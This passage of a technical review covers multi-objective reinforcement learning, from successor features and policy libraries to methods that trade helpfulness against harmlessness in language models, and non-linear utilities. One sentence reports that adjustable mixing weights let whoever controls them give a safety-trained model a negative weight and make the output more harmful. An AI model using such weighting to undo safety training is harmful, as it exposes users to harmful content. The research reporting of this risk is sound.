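where φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of the feature vector. An agent should therefore do well if it has already solved a similar task. The bound can be very loose, though. In the example it is 20 × 10 × 1 = 200, while the agent really loses 0.8.

### 250 tasks in four rooms

The main 2016 experiment tested the method on a long sequence of changing weights. The agent had to cross four connected rooms to reach a goal region, which earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. On the way it could pick up any of 12 objects in three classes. Each class had its own reward, drawn at random between −1 and 1 and redrawn every 20,000 steps. Each set of rewards defined one task. A run consisted of 250 tasks, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs.

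The experiments compared the agent with successor features to two Q-learners. One started afresh on each task. The other stored all its old policies and sometimes followed one while learning. It had to try an old policy to find out how much reward that policy earned on the new task, whereas the agent with successor features could calculate this once it had estimated the new weights.

The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of the Q-learner that reused policies, which earned about twice as much as the plain Q-learner. The comparison with policy reuse is fairer, because the plain Q-learner had to start learning from scratch 250 times.

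One version of the agent received features that predicted the rewards exactly, namely the class of any object it touched and whether it had reached the goal. Other versions learned their features from data collected on the first 20 tasks. They also beat both Q-learners, and they reached good performance faster than the version with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active in more places and so gave a more frequent training signal.

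All the agents received a signal when the task changed. The agent with successor features stored a new policy each time, with no limit on memory. Its designers proposed storing a policy only if its weights were far enough from those of the policies already stored.

### Objects that the agent had never learned to avoid

The 2018 study moved the test to a three-dimensional room of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw only through a first-person camera. The agent first learned to collect objects in a set of base tasks whose rewards were never negative, then faced nine new combinations of rewards. It performed well on new tasks almost immediately, including some where it had to avoid certain objects. Agents that learned the new tasks in the usual way eventually matched it on some tasks and sometimes overtook it.

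An agent can avoid objects because a policy for collecting one kind of object also has a successor feature for every other kind. Giving balls a negative weight lowers the score of any move that leads through them. In the 2020 study, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid stored one policy for collecting coffee and another for collecting food. When the task was to seek coffee and avoid food, the agent did well from the start. A Q-learner began with very low scores but ended slightly higher than the agent, which suggests that further learning could have improved on the stored policies.

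The choice of base tasks matters. If every object had a negative reward in every base task, weighted sums of those rewards could still describe any new task. But the best policy in each base task would be to stand still, so none of the stored policies would help the agent collect objects in a new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore left open which policies an agent should store.

### Policies that cover all weights

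*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) offered an early answer, which is to store one policy per feature, each trained with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all the others. The method's guarantee holds only when actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards are not discounted. In the example with three endings, the method would store the same two policies as before and miss the compromise again, because the (6, 6) ending is worth nothing under the weights used to train the policy that seeks goal 1 and avoids goal 2.

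*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) uses a better method from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which is to store a convex coverage set. This is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every choice of non-negative weights. If its values are exact, an agent that stores this set behaves optimally under any such weights by following one of the policies, without switching between them.

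Their algorithm builds the set by looking for the weights at which the stored policies could fall furthest short. It relies on a theorem that the largest shortfall always occurs at a corner weight, where the best stored policy changes from one to another. In the example with three endings, it would go through these steps, with weights that add up to 1:

1. It trains one policy for each goal alone. Their values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and they tie at weights of (0.5, 0.5), where each is worth 5.
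2. It trains a policy for that corner and finds the compromise, with a value of (5.4, 5.4), which is worth 5.4.
3. The new corners are at (0.54, 0.46) and (0.46, 0.54). Training there finds nothing better, so the set is complete.

This takes five rounds of training and yields three policies. When there are several corners, the algorithm starts with the one with the most room for improvement, according to an optimistic estimate.

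An incomplete set of policies may be enough if the agent can switch between them. Alegre and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After the algorithm had learned only three policies, generalised policy improvement recovered the rest of the coverage set. It can't always recover the missing policies, as the three endings show, but the submarine can probably reach many treasures by leaving a stored route partway.

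In a harder test, a simulated arm had to reach for four targets with different weights. The algorithm solved this with five policies, while two other ways of picking the next task had not matched it after 15 policies. Switching between policies clearly helped until the algorithm had five of them.

### Weights that vary from state to state

The number of policies needed to cover all weights often grows exponentially with the number of goals. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to store fewer. It builds on the option keyboard, a 2019 method in which a learned arbitrator gives the agent a new set of weights in every state. The agent uses these weights, which can be negative and don't represent anyone's preferences, to choose among its stored policies. The true weights still determine how well it has done.

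In the example with three endings, an arbitrator can reach the optimum with only the two single-goal policies. At the start it sets both weights to −1. The endings then score −10 and the first step scores −8.1, so the agent takes the first step. In the second state the arbitrator sets both weights to 1, and the agent takes the compromise for 12 instead of going back for 9. The total is 10.8.

Gupta and colleagues' arbitrator also learned a weight for every module in each state, but it couldn't have found this solution because its weights were never negative. Both Q-learning modules assign a higher value to going back than to the compromise, so no nonnegative weights would make the compromise the preferred choice.

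The 2025 algorithm alternates between training the arbitrator and checking whether the library is large enough. If some action would improve on what the trained arbitrator does, no weights can make the agent choose that action with its current policies, so the algorithm learns a new policy. Alegre and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends with no more policies than the coverage set contains, and that the agent then behaves optimally for all non-negative weights. The proof assumes that training finds the best arbitrator, which may not happen with neural networks.

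The comparison with the 2022 algorithm covered 15 runs and gave both algorithms the same amount of experience for each stored policy. The new algorithm had to use half of this experience for its arbitrator. In Minecart, a standard test with three features, it came close to the best possible performance with only two or three policies. It also did better than the 2022 algorithm on a simulated motorway.

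The clearest result came from a robot arm that had to carry a block, with two, four, six or eight target locations as features. The new algorithm's lead grew with the number of features. A control version, which picked its training tasks at random, came closer to the full algorithm as features were added, so the state-dependent weights probably account for much of the growing lead, more than the careful choice of policies. The new algorithm's total computing time was similar to or lower than that of the other methods because it had fewer policies to learn and compare.

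When the weights change, the agent still needs no new training, but only because its arbitrator has already trained on many different weights. This design replaces some of the work of storing policies with learning how to combine them.

In these experiments, all the stored policies shared one network, which received a policy's weights as an input. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes similar networks that take a description of a policy and the current weights as inputs. These networks can estimate the values of policies that the agent never trained separately, and the agent then uses generalised policy improvement to choose among the estimates. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how the agent learns the successor features but keeps the same rule for choosing actions.

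*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) deals with teams, where the assumption that only the rewards change is likely to fail. A robot's successor features depend on how its teammates behave. When the teammates receive new objectives, the robot's stored values can be wrong even if its own weights have not changed. The paper proposes making the teammates' objectives another input to the network.

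## Helpfulness against harmlessness when a language model writes

The developer of a chat assistant may also want to change the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining, because the two often conflict. For example, refusing a question is usually safe but does not help the user. The developer can set the balance during training, or leave the trained model unchanged and set the balance while it writes.

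For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model that maximises only this reward tends to drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, normally the model as it was before RLHF. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximise

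E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers written by π. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for R and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). This is largest when π equals π*. The maximum, β log Z, is the soft value of the prompt. Since Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers, the soft value lies between their average reward and their highest reward.

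### A limit instead of a weight

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm. A reward model R learned the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learned the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so it gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative scores.

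Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Since that is hard to guarantee, the method limits the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ −d

The designer sets the cost limit d, and training adjusts the weight λ, which is never negative. The language model trains on R − λC. The weight rises when the average cost of recent answers is above d, so that harm counts for more, and falls when the average is below d, so that helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, estimates separate advantages for reward and cost and divides the two training terms by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't inflate the update.

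A limit on the average cost can be easier to set than a weight because it doesn't have to be retuned when the scale of the reward changes. Suppose the reference model answers a risky question harmfully half the time and otherwise refuses. The harmful answer has R = 2 and C = 1, the refusal has R = 0 and C = −1, and β = 1. If the average cost may be at most −0.5, the model can answer harmfully at most a quarter of the time, which requires a weight of λ ≈ 1.55. If the reward model is then retrained and all its scores double, keeping λ at 1.55 raises the share of harmful answers to 71%, whereas keeping the limit raises λ to 2.55 and leaves the share at 25%.

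A nonzero limit still depends on the scale of the cost model. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

### Results on a 2023 model

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and went through three rounds of collecting comparisons and training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The model's Elo rating, a score calculated from human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

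The new prompts and comparisons contributed to these gains, so the gains don't measure the effect of the multiplier alone. A better test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but hurt the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but worse than Safe RLHF.

This doesn't prove that every fixed weight is worse. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is normally one fixed λ whose best policy is also the best policy under the limit. The self-adjusting multiplier may have reached a value that the seven trials missed, or the changes in λ may have helped the model learn. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

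Separating the two judgements also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but on only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

A developer can change the balance after training by steering a frozen model as it writes. The simplest method, best-of-N, generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This wastes most of the text, and the user has to wait for all N answers.

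*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) scores unfinished answers instead. It trains a value function, called a prefix scorer, to predict the reward if the frozen model completed the answer by itself. One version learns from the final rewards of the frozen model's own answers. The other, CD-Q, moves each estimate towards the average of the estimates one token later, much as Sarsa does. CD-Q can also learn from answers that another model wrote.

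The scorer can steer the model one token or one block at a time. In the first method, it multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the answer so far with that token added. In the second, the model writes several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats from there.

Steering by blocks worked better than steering word by word. When the reward was simply the length of the answer, choosing among 6 continuations per block did about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. On a combined reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, block-by-block steering brought a substantial improvement, though less than best-of-N, while word-by-word steering brought little. The scorer's accuracy may have limited block-by-block steering, since even on complete answers the scorer predicted people's preferences only 63% of the time,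 compared with 71% for the reward model.

A developer can use a separate scorer for each goal and add up their values with any weights. Mudgal and colleagues tested this with answer length and a single reward that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Steering by the reward alone made answers longer. Subtracting a length value kept them at their original length without retraining, but with some loss of quality. Because helpfulness and harmlessness shared one reward, the test does not show how well the method trades one against the other.

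*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* sets the weights automatically.

For each new block, this 2025 paper's method estimates the weights that would best protect the goal currently served worst. It beat equal weights with up to ten goals, although both methods did worse as the number of goals grew.

### Mixing models trained on different goals

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, begin with one fully trained language model per goal and combine their probabilities. Their method, multi-objective decoding, rests on the formula for the best policy. If model i is optimal for reward Rᵢ, then πᵢ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(Rᵢ(y)/β). Raise each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If the weights add up to 1,

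Πᵢ πᵢ(y)^wᵢ ∝ π_ref(y) exp( Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(y) / β )

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward. Each model's Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. So for complete answers, the mixture is exact for any weights and needs no further training.

The penalty makes this possible, because without it each model would learn to give only the answer that scores highest for its own goal. Shi and colleagues use an example with four answers. The first scores 1 for goal 1 and −1 for goal 2, and the second does the reverse. Of the other two, one scores 0 for both goals and the other scores ½ for both, which makes it the best compromise. Models trained without the penalty never give either of these two answers, so their output probabilities can't be used to identify the compromise. With the penalty, every answer that the reference model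 might give keeps some probability, and that probability reflects the answer's reward.

There are too many possible answers to list, so in practice the method mixes the models one token at a time. It picks the token z with the largest Πᵢ πᵢ(z | text so far)^wᵢ, which is also the token with the largest weighted sum of the models' logits (the scores they convert into probabilities). The models must divide text into the same tokens.

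### Why the words do not combine exactly

Suppose β = 0.5 and two goals have equal weights. An answer can begin with opening A or opening B. In the reference model, A leads to two equally likely endings, which score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two goals. B always leads to (0.6, 0.6). For goal 1, the soft value of A is

0.5 × log( (e^(1/0.5) + e^0) / 2 ) ≈ 0.72

and it is the same for goal 2. But both endings have a combined reward of 0.5, so A's true combined soft value is 0.5.

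| Opening | Soft value, goal 1 | Soft value, goal 2 | Average | True combined soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After opening A, each specialised model would choose its own preferred ending 88% of the time. The average of 0.72 therefore includes the values of two endings that can't both happen. Summing the values from separate Q-learning modules causes the same error, except that each module takes an ordinary maximum over its own action values.

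If the reference model is equally likely to start with A or B, the correct policy starts with A 45% of the time. Mixing the probabilities of complete answers gives 45%, while mixing next-word probabilities gives 56%. Shi and colleagues' method always takes the most likely token, so it always starts with A and earns a combined reward of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Mixing next-word probabilities gives the wrong figure because each partial answer has its own constant Z, which differs between A and B and so no longer cancels. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce performance.

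This example is small enough to check the bound on such errors from *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. For two equally weighted goals and a single later choice, the error is at most

(β/2) × D, where D = −2 log Σ √(π₁π₂)

and the sum runs over the possible endings. D is a measure of distance called the Rényi divergence of order ½. After opening A, the models give the endings probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, in opposite orders, so D ≈ 0.87 and the limit is 0.22. This is exactly the gap between 0.72 and 0.50.

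A stronger penalty reduces the error by keeping the models closer together. At β = 2, the averaged value of A falls to 0.56 and the mixture correctly prefers B. The error may also be harmless when the goals are compatible. In the same paper, one robot policy stacked Lego blocks and another avoided an obstacle. With the obstacle present, the stacking policy hit it every time and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. Adding their soft values produced a policy that avoided the obstacle and succeeded all 10 times.

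Controlled decoding doesn't make this error because its values are average rewards under the frozen model, and averages add up exactly. It gives A a combined value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.6. But these values don't account for later steering. Suppose a third opening leads with equal probability to (1, 1) or (0.2, 0.2). Its average is 0.6, the same as B's, even though a steered model would usually reach the better ending. The opening's soft value is 0.75. The agnostic modules in Pac-Boy had the same weakness.

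Another option is to score each candidate word as if one specialised model will write the rest. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) describes an earlier method, Collab, that picks the word with the highest such score. Like generalised policy improvement, Collab never adds together scores that assume incompatible endings, but it can miss answers that need several models in turn. According to the paper, the resulting values can fall short of the optimal ones.

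### Averaging parameters instead of probabilities

Running several models at once is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, also train one model per goal, but then average the models' parameters:

θ = Σᵢ wᵢ θᵢ

The result is a single model that costs no more to run than the original. Changing the weights requires only a new average.

It is not obvious why averaging the models' parameters should work, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. The second is that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front. Both depend on the models starting from the same pretrained network, which keeps their parameters close. Rame and colleagues prove approximate versions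 of both only for a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote summaries, a series of averages of the models from two training runs gave nearly the same front as many separate runs with different reward weights. On news articles, the area between the front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for the averages and 0.340 for the separate runs. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the averages and 1.186 for the separate runs.

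Shi and colleagues prove that averaging models' parameters can fail even when each model is optimal for its own reward. One of their examples concerns attention, the part of a network that multiplies "query" and "key" values together. Reversing the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so two models can behave identically with opposite parameters. Those parameters average to zero, which destroys the behaviour. The example shows that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a useful average, although models that start from the same network are unlikely to end up so far apart.

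In Shi and colleagues' experiments, mixing probabilities generally beat averaging parameters. With three equally weighted goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), the total reward was 12.8% higher. Retraining for each set of weights did better than mixing at balancing harmlessness with humour, and slightly better at balancing helpfulness with safety.

Mixing was less predictable when the models had very different skills. The researchers combined a coding model with two general ones. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0, below all three original models.

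Adjustable weights also create a risk, because anyone who controls them can use the safety-trained model to make the mixture more harmful. When Shi and colleagues gave that model a negative weight, the mixture's harmfulness rose steadily.

### Which method gives the better balance

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared four adjustable methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, all starting from Alpaca-7B. Two of them keep the language model frozen and guide it with reward models that score every possible next token. GenARM trains one reward model per goal and adds their scores. PARM, the method the paper introduces, uses a single reward model that takes the weights on the two goals as an input and is trained with many different weights.

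Each method generated answers at 11 weight settings. Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that a method's results match or beat. The last column measures how closely the results follow the requested weights. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | Models trained | Models running | Hypervolume | Match to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 2 language models | 1 | 69.8 | 1.40 |
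| Multi-objective decoding | 2 language models | 2 | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 2 reward models | 3 | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 1 reward model | 2 | 113.4 | 2.59 |

GenARM reached a good range of outcomes but was the worst at matching the requested balance. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training its reward models separately, because the models can conflict when their scores are added. PARM learns the trade-off before the model starts writing, so its advantage comes from doing part of the combining during training. *UniARM* (2026) also uses a single reward model for all goals.

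The comparison leaves out models trained for one fixed balance. Chittepu and colleagues included them in July 2026, using two models with 3 billion parameters. For the methods that work during generation, they first chose λ, the weight on cost, by generating answers to a small set of prompts and searching for the value that would bring the average cost down to the limit. The search is easy because the average cost never rises as λ increases. It gave 0.6 for the Llama model, and any of these methods can use the resulting score, R − λC. The theory behind λ applies directly to choosing between complete answers, but Chittepu and colleagues call using it to steer word by word a heuristic.

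On 1,024 test prompts for the Llama model, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N came closest to it among the methods that don't change the model's weights. Best-of-N was also more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler training method, and about as harmless. The word-by-word methods made answers safer but less helpful than the original model's. CD-Q was the strongest of these methods, probably because the others lack a proper value function for unfinished answers. One uses a reward model trained only on complete answers, and another assumes that every part of a preferred answer is itself preferable.

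The ranking was similar with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but its scores for best-of-N hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models, so both of its ratings seem to reflect general quality. Chittepu and colleagues also had to write their own version of CD-Q, which may not match the original.

Mudgal and colleagues had found the opposite order, with best-of-N and block-by-block steering outperforming ordinary RLHF. They compared methods at equal distances from the reference model, which favors methods that work well with small changes. Safe RLHF may do better in the newer test partly because training can move the model further from the reference.

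In *EnchTable* (2025), restricting which tokens a coding model could choose cut its rate of unsafe answers from 63% to 50%, and adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut it to 28%. Both methods also made the model worse at coding, the reminder more than the restriction.

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to methods that need no training. In its test of a Llama 2 chat model, SCANS, which acts during generation, refused 99% of malicious questions and under 1% of safe ones. The trained alternative, SafeDecoding, refused all the malicious questions but also 54% of the safe ones. However, SafeDecoding appears to be the same method that *EnchTable* counts as working during generation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training.

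### Computing cost and deployed models

Training takes a lot of computation but happens once, while steering slows down every answer. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) measured the slowdown from several safety methods on models with 8 billion parameters. Its own method took about twice as long per answer as the unsteered model, forcing a safe opening took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long, and a method that contrasts the predictions of two models took 4.8 to 5.4 times as long.

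The number of extra models also affects generation time. In Lin and colleagues' test with three goals and a 7-billion-parameter model, a version of multi-objective decoding that uses small guide models took 59 seconds to generate 512 tokens, while GenARM took 48 seconds and PARM took 39. By comparison, adjusting the weights to protect the worst-served goal added less than 4.5% to the time taken by controlled decoding with fixed weights.

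A developer who wants one balance for millions of users therefore has good reason to train it into the model. Steering makes more sense when each customer wants a different balance, or when the model is too large to retrain. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter reward model successfully guided a frozen 65-billion-parameter model.

Developers of deployed models have reported handling safety during training. Dai and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI on GPT-4 and from Anthropic on its own models that describe using safety-related prompts, found by attacking the model, in RLHF. They also cite Meta's Llama 2 as a case where developers set the weights between separate reward signals by hand. These accounts date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about models in 2026. They also don't rule out additional controls during generation. Dai and colleagues recommend checks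 before and after the model writes, even for a model trained with Safe RLHF.

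## Preferences that no fixed weights can express

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, whose values for two goals are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A designer who wants both goals served might well prefer (4, 4), but no fixed weights give it the highest score. If goal 1 has weight w between 0 and 1 and goal 2 has weight 1 − w, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the other two score 10w and 10(1 − w). Those two scores add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5.

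In the earlier example with three endings, the compromise was worth 5.4 and won for a narrow range of weights. If it is worth only 4, no weights make it win. The compromise then lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, and a designer who slowly shifts the weights will see the agent jump from one extreme to the other.

### The average outcome and each outcome

The agent could also toss a coin before each episode to choose between the extreme policies. Its average outcome is then (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both goals. Whether the coin is a better choice depends on how people value outcomes.

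A utility function turns the results on all the goals into one number. One example is the minimum, which counts only the goal with the lowest result. Applied to the average outcome, it gives the coin 5 and the balanced policy 4. Applied to each episode, it gives the coin 0, because one goal always gets nothing, and the balanced policy still gets 4.

Preferences can apply to average results over many runs or to the result of each single run, and each approach suits some problems. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) give an example of each in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. A delivery company makes many trips and cares about average time and fuel, while a medical patient has a treatment once and cares about its benefits and side effects in that one case. With a weighted sum, both approaches give the same answer.

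Fixed weights don't reliably produce the coin toss either. With equal weights, both extremes and every mixture of them score 5, so the combined reward doesn't favor mixing. Shelton's agent on the two-loop track had the same problem.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third possibility, which is to apply the utility at every step. Harm from a car's collisions rises steeply with force, and many light bumps don't add up to the harm of one heavy crash. They argue that a single task can need all three, and give the example of an employer who assigns three workers to three jobs involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 per day and again around 400 per month. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker takes in 17.5 a day on the worst job, which is below the daily threshold but comes to 525 over 30 days. To keep that worker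 below 400, a colleague must do the job on about nine days, taking in at least 28 each day. A schedule based only on daily doses or only on monthly doses will therefore miss one of the two harms.

### Remembering what has been earned

Ordinary value learning relies on rewards adding up. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows, whatever happened before. Scoring an episode by the smallest of the goals' total rewards breaks this, because the value of another unit of reward for goal 1 depends on how much reward has already accumulated for each goal.

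*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step yields a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and always leads to the same state, where the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If the agent remembers its first reward, it can pick the other one and always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If it sees only the current state, it picks the wrong reward half the time, and its utility averages 2.

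The standard remedy is to add the accumulated rewards to the state. *AETDICE* (2026) shows that an ordinary reward then suffices. Write u for the utility function, and let each step's reward be

u(total after this step) − u(total before this step)

The intermediate terms cancel, so over an episode these rewards add up to the utility of the final total (if u is 0 at the start). Homeostatic rewards are computed from a similar difference in drives. In the two-step example, the first step earns 0, and the second earns 4 if the agent picks the missing reward and 0 otherwise. A standard single-reward learner can use these rewards.

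To know its running total, this agent must keep measuring rewards after deployment, which an ordinary trained agent doesn't need to do. Vamplew and Foale point out that robots often train with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras that won't be available later. A model that predicts rewards can replace the sensors, but it predicts averages. In the example, it would predict (2, 2) after the first step, so the agent couldn't tell which reward was missing. If a separate route guaranteed (3, 3), the agent should take it only when it can't observe its actual rewards. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with predicted rewards from the start if the real ones will be unavailable after deployment.

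When people care about the average outcome, there is another approach. Let Jᵢ be the policy's average return on goal i. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proposes following the gradient of a smooth utility U of these averages, which by the chain rule is

∇U = Σᵢ (∂U/∂Jᵢ) ∇Jᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the goals' gradients, but the weights change with the agent's current performance. If the agent follows the (10, 0) policy 70% of the time and the (0, 10) policy the other 30%, its average is (7, 3). A utility function that approximates the minimum of the two averages then puts nearly all the weight on goal 2, which pushes the agent back towards an even mix.

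The minimum itself has a kink where the goals are equal, so the paper suggests a soft version:

U = Σᵢ Jᵢ e^(−αJᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(−αJᵢ)

A large α brings U close to the minimum, and a small one brings it close to the plain average. The balanced policy scores 4 for any α and beats both extremes once α exceeds about 0.04. But the formula has the flaw that an agent could raise its score by giving up reward. With α = 1, an outcome of (2, 0) scores 0.24 and (10, 0) scores only 0.0005, although (10, 0) is at least as good on both goals.

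### Value function interference

Agents can still fail if they learn a separate value for each goal, as modular agents do, and apply the utility only when choosing an action. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues found such failures in tests with tabular Q-learning, even when every learned value was correct.

The utility in the tests is twice the result on goal 1 minus the product of the results on goals 2 and 3, both of which are negative. Action 1 gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and action 2 always gives (8, −3, −3).

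| | Result the agent learns | Utility of that result | Average utility of each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | (7, −3, −3) | 5 | 9 |
| Action 2 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 | 7 |

If each outcome matters, action 1 is better, since both of its results are worth 9. But the agent stores only the average of the two results, and that average is worth only 5, so it picks action 2. The researchers call this value function interference. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes at each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Very high learning rates sometimes helped, because the estimate then stays close to the latest outcome instead of the average, but such rates rarely work in larger tasks.

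The damage comes from averaging several futures of the same action, not from conflict between gradients. In the two-goal bandit, a change to a shared parameter helped one goal and hurt the other. Here the agent uses tables, and no goal's update affects another's value, so separate networks or gradient projection wouldn't fix the problem.

The problem also occurs when nothing in the environment is random. In a second task, the agent first chooses between two rooms. In room B it can take (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and in room C it can take (8, −3, −3) or something much worse. Both options in room B are worth 9, while the better option in room C is worth 7. Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so its estimate for entering room B drifts towards the average of the two options, which is worth only 5, and the agent goes to room C. Room B looks better only while the estimate is close to one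 of its two options, within about 15% of the distance between them.

One remedy is to break ties the same way every time. Always choosing the lower-numbered action reduced failed trials by 1,493, nearly 30% of all trials. That rule also nudges the agent towards room B, which has the lower number, but consistency explains most of the gain, because always choosing the higher-numbered action reduced failures by almost as much (1,385).

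Some settings still failed in every trial. The researchers suspected that the agent's preferred action in room B kept changing while its estimates settled, which mixes the two results just as random tie-breaking does. To test this, they made one of the options worse by 0.0001 on goal 1. Nearly all trials then succeeded, even with random tie-breaking, although the change made the task no more rewarding. Agents with deep networks may be more vulnerable to this problem, since earlier work found that the preferred actions of DQN and similar agents change very often during training.

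### Small errors near a limit

Value estimates are often too high. If the error is the same for every action, it doesn't change which action has the highest weighted sum, but it can change which has the highest non-linear utility.

Vamplew and colleagues tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal policies. Fixed weights can select only four of them. The researchers added errors to the policies' true values, rather than learning the values, and recorded which policy each rule chose in 1,000 trials with randomly drawn weights or limits. One rule maximised treasure subject to a time limit. Another, the Chebyshev rule, minimised the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point.

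Errors that were the same for every policy never changed the weighted sum's choice. The time-limit rule made many mistakes with even the smallest of these errors, and almost always chose wrongly with large ones. The Chebyshev rule made fewer mistakes than the time-limit rule but more than the weighted sum. In one case with a limit of 13 steps, a policy took 14 steps to collect a treasure of 18.5. An error of 2.5 made it appear to meet the limit, which moved it from eighth place to first. Errors that differed between policies did cause the weighted sum to choose wrongly, but less often than they did for the time-limit rule.

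This simulation models errors in a choice among ten known policies, so its failure rates don't predict those of a real learner. But the mechanism should apply to any rule with a sharp limit. A designer who uses a hard safety limit because it seems more reliable than a weight gets a rule that depends on very accurate values near that limit.

The paper suggests two further remedies for interference but does not test them. An agent could learn the whole distribution of outcomes, which would show that both results of action 1 are worth 9. Or it could learn a single value from the differences in utility described above. This second remedy is the simplest sound method for these preferences, and it removes the interference. But it combines the goals into one reward, so it gives up the advantages of separate values, such as clearer explanations and quick changes of preference.

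### What one reward can express

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, extended Sutton's reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, can be explained as a means of maximising reward. They argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals and also attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They replied that weighted sums miss outcomes in concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict priority, where any gain on one goal outweighs every gain on another.

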